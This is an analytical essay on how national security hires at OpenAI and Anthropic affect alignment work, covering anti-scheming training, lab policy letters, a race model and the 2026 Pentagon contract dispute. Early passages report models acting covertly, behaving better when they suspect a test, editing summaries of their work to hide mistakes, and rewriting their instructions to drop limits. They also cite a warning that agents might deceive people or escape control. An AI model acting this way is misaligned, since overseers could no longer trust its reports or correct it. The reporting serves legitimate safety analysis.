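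The researchers wrote a short set of principles forbidding covert action and telling the model to report conflicts openly. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about these principles before acting. They then tested both models on 26 evaluations covering more than 180 scenarios, most of them unlike anything in the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

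That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, but some of it may not be real. After the training, the models wrote more often that they might be taking a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the models' reasoning to strengthen the belief that they were being tested, and more common when they weakened it. The training seems to have made the models both more honest and better at noticing tests, and the researchers could not fully separate the two effects. A few serious cases of deception also remained.

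OpenAI's later disclosures suggest that the problem persists outside such experiments. In September 2026 it described six more cases of misaligned behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. GPT-5.6 Sol had altered summaries of its own work during training to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. An unreleased model had rewritten summaries of its instructions to disregard its normal limits, and OpenAI found 27 instances of summary editing. These edits closely resemble the covert actions that the study aimed to prevent. Alongside the cases, OpenAI published a procedure that lets any employee flag misaligned behaviour and ask the company to disclose it, although technical staff decide whether to do so.

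In October, OpenAI also rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The new version's foundation is faithfulness to what people intend rather than to the literal wording of their instructions. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI admitted that its current models do not fully follow the document and said it was looking for training methods that would help.

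A published study shows that its researchers had the time, models and permission to do it, but not how many other projects managers turned down or how long the researchers will stay. Mikita Balesni, one of the anti-scheming study's lead authors, was among the safety researchers OpenAI later fired.

Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that carry out alignment experiments, makes it harder still to judge a lab's alignment effort by counting people. If such agents work well, a lab can expand its alignment research by giving them more computing power, without changing its staff. It could also keep every researcher and still cut the work by moving that computing power elsewhere. CNAS's worry about models that help build their successors also applies to a lab that relies on such agents.

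### Christiano's seat on the safety committee

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the US government on testing frontier models, including for abilities that matter to national security. His government job was at the Commerce Department, so he is not a national security veteran in the sense used here, but he knows parts of both fields.

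Christiano can vote on the Foundation's board and on the committee, including on whether to delay a release. He is a non-voting observer on the corporation's board, so he has no direct vote on its budget or on how it divides computing power between alignment and products. He remains an adviser at the Commerce Department's testing centre, where, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI. That restriction does not limit what he can do on the committee.

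In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were subjective guesses. He argued that AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research, which could make them improve very quickly. Developers also train their agents to earn as much reward as they can, and an agent might learn to get it by deceiving people or escaping their control. Rapid improvement would leave little time to correct this. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

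The appointment suggests that the committee needed someone like him. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Schulman, then the head of alignment science, and the heads of preparedness and safety systems, all employees who ultimately answered to Sam Altman. The independent committee that replaced it in September had four directors: Kolter, Nakasone, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Kolter is an expert on making AI systems robust, including against tricks that get past a chatbot's refusals, so he could follow an argument about alignment. But for about two years the committee had Nakasone, a retired general, and no one who had made a career of alignment.

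OpenAI gained independence by removing its own managers, but it lost their specialist knowledge. It could have appointed an outside alignment researcher at the same time, but it waited until 2026. The delay lends some support to the people who complained in 2024 about eminent directors with the wrong expertise. It does not show that Nakasone resisted alignment work. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, including Nakasone, took loss of control. A new director would be unlikely to say otherwise about his colleagues in public, but Christiano was blunt about the company in the same statement.

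Adding one more expert to a committee may not change much inside the company. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz observes that Robinson worries more about ordinary harms than human extinction, and blames the companies' culture more than any missing rule. Anthropic has had similar complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

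### Relative and absolute crowding out

The evidence for absolute crowding out is weak after 2024. OpenAI did lose alignment researchers that year, but those who left complained about products, and nobody has documented a second loss on that scale. The people who left in 2026 were mostly leaders, and OpenAI says its safety teams are growing. Anthropic hired several of the people OpenAI lost. Alignment work at OpenAI may have shrunk in a way that outsiders cannot see, particularly in computing power, for which there are no figures. The new requirements for evidence of alignment make this less likely, because someone has to produce the evidence.

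Relative crowding out is more likely, and it probably happened in two ways. OpenAI's plan to add about 3,500 employees, mostly outside safety, would reduce alignment's share of the company unless the alignment team grew almost as fast. In that case, building and selling products would take its place. Alignment's share of all protective work probably also fell, at least for a while, when OpenAI moved production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026. Because those engineers came from production, alignment may not have lost any researchers.

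## Have the labs' arguments moved toward competition with China?

OpenAI and Anthropic were urging the American government to stay ahead of China before several of their best-known veterans arrived, and the labs used much the same language afterwards. Some of the veterans have become persuasive advocates for that argument, and they say very little in public about misalignment. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved the other way in 2026, when he asked for mandatory tests for loss of control and then for slower development.

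The labs' public arguments matter for alignment no matter how much the labs spend on it, because a lab that persuades a government against a safety law removes one of the few outside pressures to do alignment work.

### What the labs told the White House

In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on a plan to maintain American dominance in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, all replied between 6 and 13 March. Nakasone had been on OpenAI's board for nine months by then, but Anthropic did not announce its advisory council until more than five months later.

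The table compares the replies of OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2025) with Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025).

| Lab | Pages | Mentions of China | Mentions per page | Mentions of misalignment or loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 15 | 36 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Google | 12 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

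The China column is a hand count of "China", "Chinese", "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). Where OpenAI gives the party's full name followed by its abbreviation, that counts as two mentions. The last column covers "misalignment", "misaligned" and "loss of control". Anthropic came closest to mentioning any of these when it asked for a study of what might be needed to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". This request is one line in ten pages, at the end of a list about protecting labs from spies.

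Word counts are a crude measure of emphasis. Anthropic tends to write "adversaries" where OpenAI writes "the PRC", so the real difference is smaller than six to one. Anthropic's announcement of its council is largely about strategic competition but names China only twice, both times in the title of a commission on which two members serve. The labs were also answering an administration that had asked them about dominance, so a company that worried a great deal about misalignment might still have left it out of its letter. There is no matching set of letters from before the veterans arrived, so the table shows the labs' positions in March 2025 but not how much they had changed.

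The labs' requests to the government are more revealing than how often they named China. OpenAI made five groups of proposals and used China to argue for each. It proposed exempting AI companies that work voluntarily with the federal government from state rules on frontier models, and noted that this would take an act of Congress. It gave California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, as an example of such rules. It argued that these laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Six of the 36 mentions of China support OpenAI's position on copyright. If Chinese developers can train on everything and American ones can't, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

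Critics of the veterans fear that labs will use China in this way. OpenAI was citing China both to escape safety rules and to win a dispute with publishers that has little to do with national security.

Anthropic cited the same rival to argue for more oversight. It reported that R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government must be able to test any powerful model, foreign or American. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body. It also thought the government should require companies like itself to run tests if evidence of critical security risks emerged.

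In its letter, Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, but did not use China as an argument. The letter mentions China only twice, both times in connection with patents, and Google's public summary of it refers only to a "global AI competition". Google also complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI.

A lab can cite China to support testing, and it can oppose state safety laws while barely mentioning China, so how often it mentions China is weak evidence of whether it is turning away from safety. More worryingly, all three left out misalignment.

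### Before and after the appointments

When OpenAI appointed Driscoll, the former Army Secretary, in November 2026, it said he would work with officials, companies and universities on what it calls "democratic AI", The Straits Times reported. OpenAI had used that phrase before he joined, in its March 2025 letter to the White House. In January 2025 it had also published an *Economic Blueprint* that called for aligning AI with democratic values, according to AGORA's *AI in America* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Nakasone was on the board by then, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs and a political strategist by background, signed the March letter.

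OpenAI explained that democratic AI involves a free market, freedom for developers and users who follow common standards, and a ban on governments using AI to control their citizens or threaten other countries. These are reasonable goals, but none of them concerns whether a model does what its developers intend. A system could satisfy all three and still deceive the people running it. When policy people talk about AI that is "aligned" with American values, they usually mean something different from what alignment researchers mean, so a reader could easily mistake a lab's discussion of China for one about alignment.

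The best evidence of a real change at OpenAI comes from Katrina Mulligan, a national security veteran who ran the company's work with government. She said on a July 2025 panel, recorded in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), that when she joined about a year and a half earlier, she was nearly the only person there with a national security background. Since then, she had noticed a shift away from "a defensive crouch" and from talking about risk all the time, "which is pretty much all we did". She said people now also discussed what would happen if the country missed the opportunity, and she thought the balance was getting closer to right.

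A national security veteran says that talk of risk has given way to talk of opportunity during the period when veterans arrived, and she welcomes the change. Her statement clearly supports the critics' argument. Later in the panel, she said the biggest risk from AI was "keeping on doing things the same way".

But she did not say that she or any other veteran caused the shift, and there are other likely causes. A new president had taken office and wanted to hear about dominance. That March, Google also complained about too much talk of risk. It is also unclear whether "we" meant OpenAI or everyone who discussed AI with officials. She still advised against starting with battlefield uses, which she thought needed more testing, and said the government should be able to look "under the hood" of frontier models before their release. That access could help outsiders find a misaligned model, although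 she did not give that as her reason.

Anthropic used nearly the same wording before and after the council. In March 2025 it wanted export controls to give the United States a "durable lead" and hoped the country would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". In August it said the council would help America and its allies build "enduring technological advantages". Between those statements, Anthropic responded to the White House's newly published plan. *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* called strict export controls and transparency standards the crucial next steps for "securing American AI leadership", thereby recommending transparency, a safety measure, as a way to beat China.

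Amodei held the same view of export controls. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that Amodei saw DeepSeek's success as a reason to keep or tighten the controls, because China already had the engineers, power and money, and lacked only the chips. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving Chinese-owned companies based in other countries, which cost it revenue. The interviewer half-jokingly suggested that giving up money on principle was now Chhabra's job. Chhabra replied that the policy was "very much a leadership decision", consistent with what Amodei had long said. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic hired someone who agreed with its chief executive about China, though Chhabra may have been modest or loyal in crediting the leadership.

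### Chhabra's three races

Chhabra gave ChinaTalk the interview on 4 September 2025, eight days after Anthropic announced its council. It is a good test of how much of a senior veteran's public case is about misalignment.

He divided the competition with China into three races. In the race to the frontier, countries compete to build the most capable models, which takes electricity, talent and chips. In the race for diffusion, they compete over whose AI the rest of the world uses. In the race for adoption, they compete to put AI to work fastest in their own companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies. Chhabra had described the same three races at the Aspen Security Forum in July, where he said America could win the first two and still suffer a "strategic surprise" if it adopted AI too slowly. OpenAI had already called for "winning diffusion" in its March letter.

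Export controls help with all three, in his account. America expects to have an advantage in chips for several years, and Chinese data centres that run on American chips can train frontier models, serve foreign customers and support the Chinese military. He accepted that China would eventually make its own advanced chips and that nothing was likely to stop it, but said that in the meantime "we shouldn't try to make this a close race." Anthropic expected "transformative capabilities" within about three years, and he argued that even someone only 60% or 70% confident of that should prepare for it.

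The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, then quoted Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Chhabra defended the idea by pointing to the Cold War, when Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom and did not aim for a fixed two-generation lead. He said that looser rule came in after the Soviet Union collapsed, when America had no great rival preparing to fight it. If China is now such a rival, the old approach makes sense again.

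Chhabra asked whether, with transformative capabilities on the way, America should take "more risks now" to achieve dominance. He meant the risks of restricting trade, such as lost sales and angry allies, and was not suggesting that labs should cut corners on safety.

Misalignment and loss of control did not come up in the interview. Chhabra came closest when he discussed Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which prevents misuse by people. Schneider never asked about misalignment directly, but several of his questions gave Chhabra a chance to raise it. When Schneider brought up the "weird sci-fi stuff" that might follow from rapid progress, Chhabra talked about the cost of cyberattacks. When Schneider asked which futures people should take seriously, Chhabra talked about materials and manufacturing. Chhabra also said, unprompted, that one of his greatest worries was whether the physical world,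 by which he meant factories and the defence industry, was ready for the new capabilities.

Someone who knew Anthropic only from this interview would think that the main danger of advanced AI was that China might get it first. That focus is natural, since the interview was about competition with China and Chhabra's job is national security policy. He may discuss misalignment at length with colleagues. But Anthropic justifies its existence by the dangers of advanced AI, and he was explaining the stakes to people who work on policy.

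Chhabra himself made the best argument for worrying about that when he explained why the White House needed an office for technology competition. He said it mattered to have people whose job was to wake up every day thinking about China's technology war, because otherwise trade and diplomatic interests would prevail, and "if that interest isn't at the table, it has a real impact". The same is true of alignment. If the people a lab sends to Washington all specialise in China, cyberattacks and weapons, officials will hear about those subjects, even if nobody at the lab decided to play down misalignment.

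### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of competition reply that a country far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, so a bigger lead over China itself contributes to alignment. Chhabra did not make this argument in the interview, but it is the strongest link between his position and that of the alignment researchers.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a simple mathematical model that can be used to test this argument. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster if it wins. More safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

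In a simple model of a race, two teams know each other's capabilities, and safety is the winner's chance of avoiding disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is how much each team minds the other winning. If *e* is 0, neither team cares who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The follower can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Or it can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and then it wins and expects slightly less than *s* − Δ. Overtaking does not pay as long as

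*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The most safety the leader can afford without tempting the follower to overtake is therefore Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without prompting the follower to overtake is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would have an expected payoff of 0.25 from accepting defeat and nearly 0.3 from overtaking. The follower would therefore overtake, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 70%. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving *e* to 0.25 would allow a safety level of 0.8.

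The supporters are right, then, that a lead can improve safety. But making the two sides less afraid of each other's victory improves it just as much, and security advice may increase both the lead and the hostility, so that the effects cancel out. A veteran who stops China from stealing model weights increases the lead, Δ, as do effective export controls. A veteran who persuades officials that a Chinese victory would be a national catastrophe increases the hostility, *e*. Safety improves only when the lead grows by a larger proportion than the hostility. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while *e* doubles from 0.5 to 1, the safety level stays at 0.4. If the lead rises only to 0.3 while *e* rises to 0.9, the level falls to about 0.33.

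Nobody can measure either number for the United States and China, so the model alone supports neither view of the veterans. Export controls may affect both numbers. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that China had restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in retaliation for some of the technology controls. But a high *e* could be a correct judgement. Someone who thinks the Chinese government would use advanced AI to dominate other countries has good reason to mind if China wins, and the model does not distinguish a realistic fear from an exaggerated one.

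The model in *Racing to the precipice* also implies that better intelligence could make a race more dangerous. According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other. Roughly, a team that knows it is only slightly behind can tell that cutting a little safety would put it in front. Anthropic's March 2025 letter asked the government to make adversaries' AI development a top intelligence priority, and former intelligence officers would be the obvious people to help. Better intelligence could also make an agreement to slow down possible, since neither side would sign one it couldn't check, but the model doesn't include agreements.

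In the model, teams also choose only once and cannot learn from near misses. A disaster hurts all of them equally, which is plausible for loss of control but not for a cyberattack on one country. The leader spends its lead on safety because it understands the risk and wants to survive, but a real company that underestimated the risk or had impatient investors might spend the lead on something else.

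The two-team model's most important omission here is that several American labs are also racing each other. The large lead over China that Chhabra wants would give American labs as a group more time, but it would not give any one of them more time against the others. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, its reason was that other companies would carry on. That reason would apply even if Chinese labs were far behind, because OpenAI and Google are close competitors. A national lead gives labs more time for alignment only if the American labs agree to use it that way or the government makes them.

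Other writers doubt that racing helps even at the national level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, and that the prize may be smaller than racers think. It disputes the common view that the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, a country that seeks the largest possible lead partly creates the competition it is trying to win.

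*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, both sides race however large the catastrophe would be, because the winner gains a great deal and both share the damage. A side that held back would still suffer the catastrophe if its rival went ahead and failed. On this account, a veteran who convinced both governments that loss of control was a real danger would not slow them down unless the governments also had a way to stop together.

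### The 2026 calls to slow down

In its letter of March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to test models and treated mandatory testing as something for later, if the evidence justified it. By June 2026, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei was calling for mandatory testing in his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential". He wanted qualified outsiders to test models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

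Anthropic had had its council for more than nine months by then, and Chhabra had been its public voice on national security since at least the previous summer. If they were pushing misalignment off the agenda, they had not persuaded the chief executive, Amodei, to drop it. Comparing his essay with the company's letter is not quite fair, because he published the essay on his own site, while the letter went to an administration that wanted to hear about dominance. He may have been equally worried in 2025. But a public demand for compulsory loss-of-control tests is harder to retract than a private worry, and officials can write it into law.

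Framing the danger as a national security issue may even have helped Amodei make his case. His main example was Mythos, Anthropic's own model, which he presented as a threat to national security. Officials who might have ignored a paper on deceptive models could see the point of testing a system like that, and Amodei listed loss of control alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. If veterans strengthen alignment work, we would expect misalignment to gain attention in roughly this way, through its association with threats that officials already understand. The evidence is weaker because no one has shown that a veteran suggested this approach.

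The approach has a drawback, because a company that describes its product as a security threat cannot choose which security measures the government takes. Two days after the essay, the government imposed the export control that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models but did nothing for alignment. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposed the order, agreed that Anthropic had increased the demand for regulation by inviting far-reaching controls.

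Amodei went further on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators in the labs, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

These proposals address problems that the argument for a national lead leaves out. Coordination across the industry would let American labs slow down without falling behind one another, and international cooperation might reduce the hostility that makes a trailing competitor cut corners on safety. The proposals are also partly compatible with export controls, since a government could use the controls to build a lead and then let its labs use some of that time for alignment work.

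Amodei's proposals are much harder to reconcile with keeping "as large of a lead as possible", taken literally. Every month that American labs spend on alignment instead of capability gives China time to catch up, so anyone who always wants the largest possible lead will always have a reason to oppose the delay. A veteran who accepts the proposals would have to say how much of the lead America should be willing to give up, and for what. The labs have not had to answer that yet either. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only one of the three steps, the outside evaluators, which takes the least time.

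## Which way did the veterans pull in the 2026 Pentagon dispute?

Two national security veterans at OpenAI helped defend a Pentagon contract that the company agreed to hours after Anthropic lost its military business. Anthropic had insisted on limiting how the armed forces could use Claude in two ways. It also had former defence and White House officials, so the dispute seems to offer a rare but imperfect comparison between labs with similar veterans and different outcomes. The comparison is imperfect because the two labs wanted nearly the same limits and disagreed mainly about how to enforce them.

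### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits that followed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under looser terms than Anthropic's commercial ones. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human oversight.

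That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, its red lines. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" into all Pentagon contracts for AI services, which extended the demand to every supplier.

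Dario Amodei argued the point by email for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei said that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defence officials said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or rushing autonomous weapons into use, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. They objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. No commander would want to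 depend on such a call. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the limits in its usage policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that the company is essential to it.

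Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards.

### OpenAI's agreement

On the evening of 26 February, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's red lines and also wanted people involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He promised further meetings with the safety teams the next day "before we decide what to do". The following afternoon he told an all-hands meeting that a deal with the Pentagon was emerging, and a few hours later he announced it (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*).

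OpenAI had accepted the clause that Anthropic rejected. The part of the contract it published allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes" and cites existing laws and Pentagon policies on the surveillance of US citizens and on autonomous weapons, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. OpenAI would also build its own technical safeguards, including classifiers that refuse prompts that seem to cross a red line and possibly extra training to make the models resist such instructions. Altman told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. OpenAI staff with security clearances would work alongside government personnel, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

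| | Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance of Americans | Usage policy bans mass surveillance | Any lawful purpose, with the relevant laws named; OpenAI says the contract bans mass domestic surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Usage policy bans lethal autonomous warfare | Any lawful purpose, with existing Pentagon policy named; models run only in the cloud, not on drones or aircraft |
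| Screening of prompts | Software scores their risk but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores | OpenAI's classifiers can refuse them |
| Company's view of military use | None directly | Cleared staff work with government personnel |

Critics objected that a limit based on existing law and policy lasts only as long as that law and policy do. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies at any time, and that the published language doesn't require it to keep its current policy on autonomous weapons. He thought the contract seemed to bind the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law. But he added that nobody could judge how firm the limits were without the full contract, which OpenAI says it cannot publish because the system is classified.

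OpenAI's limit on weapons is probably weaker than Anthropic's. Bloomberg Government noted that Altman's promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" is closer to the Pentagon's existing policy than to Anthropic's ban. OpenAI's limit on surveillance also has a gap, because the government can buy phone location data and similar records and analyse them in bulk, and it is unclear whether the law forbids this. Anthropic was reportedly particularly worried about this use. OpenAI soon amended the agreement and claimed that it now prohibited domestic surveillance, but the Center for AI Safety reported that sceptics found the wording vague enough to allow it.

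### Baker, Mulligan and Kalinowski

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and Katrina Mulligan both spoke at the all-hands meeting. One of them (Goldman does not say which) told staff that Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down because Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with his blog posts. Staff also heard about China's use of AI against dissidents abroad, but it is unclear who raised it.

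The remark about Amodei leaves out the disagreement over surveillance and weapons, but it may have been a shrewd reading of the Pentagon's mood. The California court later concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and held that this was illegal.

Mulligan, a former chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army, then defended the contract in a question-and-answer session on X. She said OpenAI had required the Pentagon to define the laws that constrained it "directly in the contract", and that this would protect against later changes in law or policy. Bullock's reading supports her on surveillance but not on weapons. When someone asked about purchased data, she conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying it, but said the contract still banned mass domestic surveillance.

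Mulligan made a better argument about usage policies, which she said "are not a guarantee of anything" on their own. She said Anthropic relied on them because its classified models ran with reduced safeguards. The California court broadly supports this, describing Anthropic's usage policy for military work as a purely contractual limit that the company has no technical means of enforcing. Mulligan didn't mention the training that Anthropic gives its models, including some of the alignment training in Claude Gov. Still, though she was also selling a contract, she was a veteran arguing for more technical controls and more involvement by AI experts, as people who think veterans strengthen safety work would expect.

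OpenAI's alignment researchers were divided. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment and safety, defended the agreement in the same session and said Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff". Leo Gao, who also works on alignment, called the added restrictions "window dressing".

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she accepted that AI has an important role in national security but objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before sufficiently defining its limits. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She also expressed deep respect for Altman and the team.

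The dates support her. Altman announced the deal about a day after promising to consult the safety teams, and he admitted that it "was definitely rushed". He said he had hurried to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry. Kalinowski did not work on alignment, so her departure is not evidence that alignment staff were losing ground. But the haste suggests that safety specialists had little time to object to a major decision. Neither Goldman nor Kahn mentions Paul Nakasone or the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's best-known power is over releases, and it may not have had a formal say in a contract to supply existing models.

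### The lawsuits

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

One of the laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. A California judge blocked the designation under this law on 26 March, according to Anthropic's brief in the other case (Anthropic, 2026). On 27 August the same court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no good reason to believe the company would sabotage its own model.

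The other law, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation made under this law, and upheld it two to one on 25 September, according to a Reuters report in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's views, since it had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy.

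The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

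### How the dispute bears on alignment

Anthropic's red lines limit what people do with a model. A perfectly aligned model could help a government watch its citizens, and might do it better than a misaligned one. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic puts alignment first. In the same week, the company dropped its pledge to pause when its safeguards fell behind.

The red line on weapons is closer to alignment than the one on surveillance. Anthropic's objection was partly that Claude was not reliable enough. A model that picks the wrong target may do so because training gave it the wrong goal, but it could also just make a mistake. The clause allowing all lawful uses matters here because a use can be lawful even if the model isn't ready for it.

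Hegseth's January strategy deals with alignment more directly. The Center for a New American Security quotes a line from it that ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A lab that delays a model to correct its behaviour therefore risks disappointing the Pentagon, a customer that has said it would rather have the model sooner. Veterans who bring a lab closer to the Pentagon may expose it to more of this pressure, even if they disagree with the strategy.

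OpenAI's safeguards offer some protection, though mostly against misuse. A classifier that reads users' prompts would not detect a model deceiving a user who made an innocent request. Axios reported that, in negotiations, OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances who could track how the military used its models and advise the government on risks. They might notice such deception, or other misaligned behaviour, in classified work that outside researchers never see. But OpenAI has described them only as cleared researchers and staff, so they may not be alignment specialists.

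The September ruling could affect alignment work at any lab that sells to the military. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude's design and operation when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Labs routinely teach models to refuse some requests as part of making them safe, and on this reading, doing so can help to make a company a supply chain risk.

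The Pentagon agreed that OpenAI may train its own models to resist forbidden instructions. OpenAI is in a safer legal position mainly because of that agreement, and a later defence secretary might not agree. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The majority might answer that the military has to know its tools will work. It cited occasions when Claude had refused official requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In one case in 2025, Claude refused some requests because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model.

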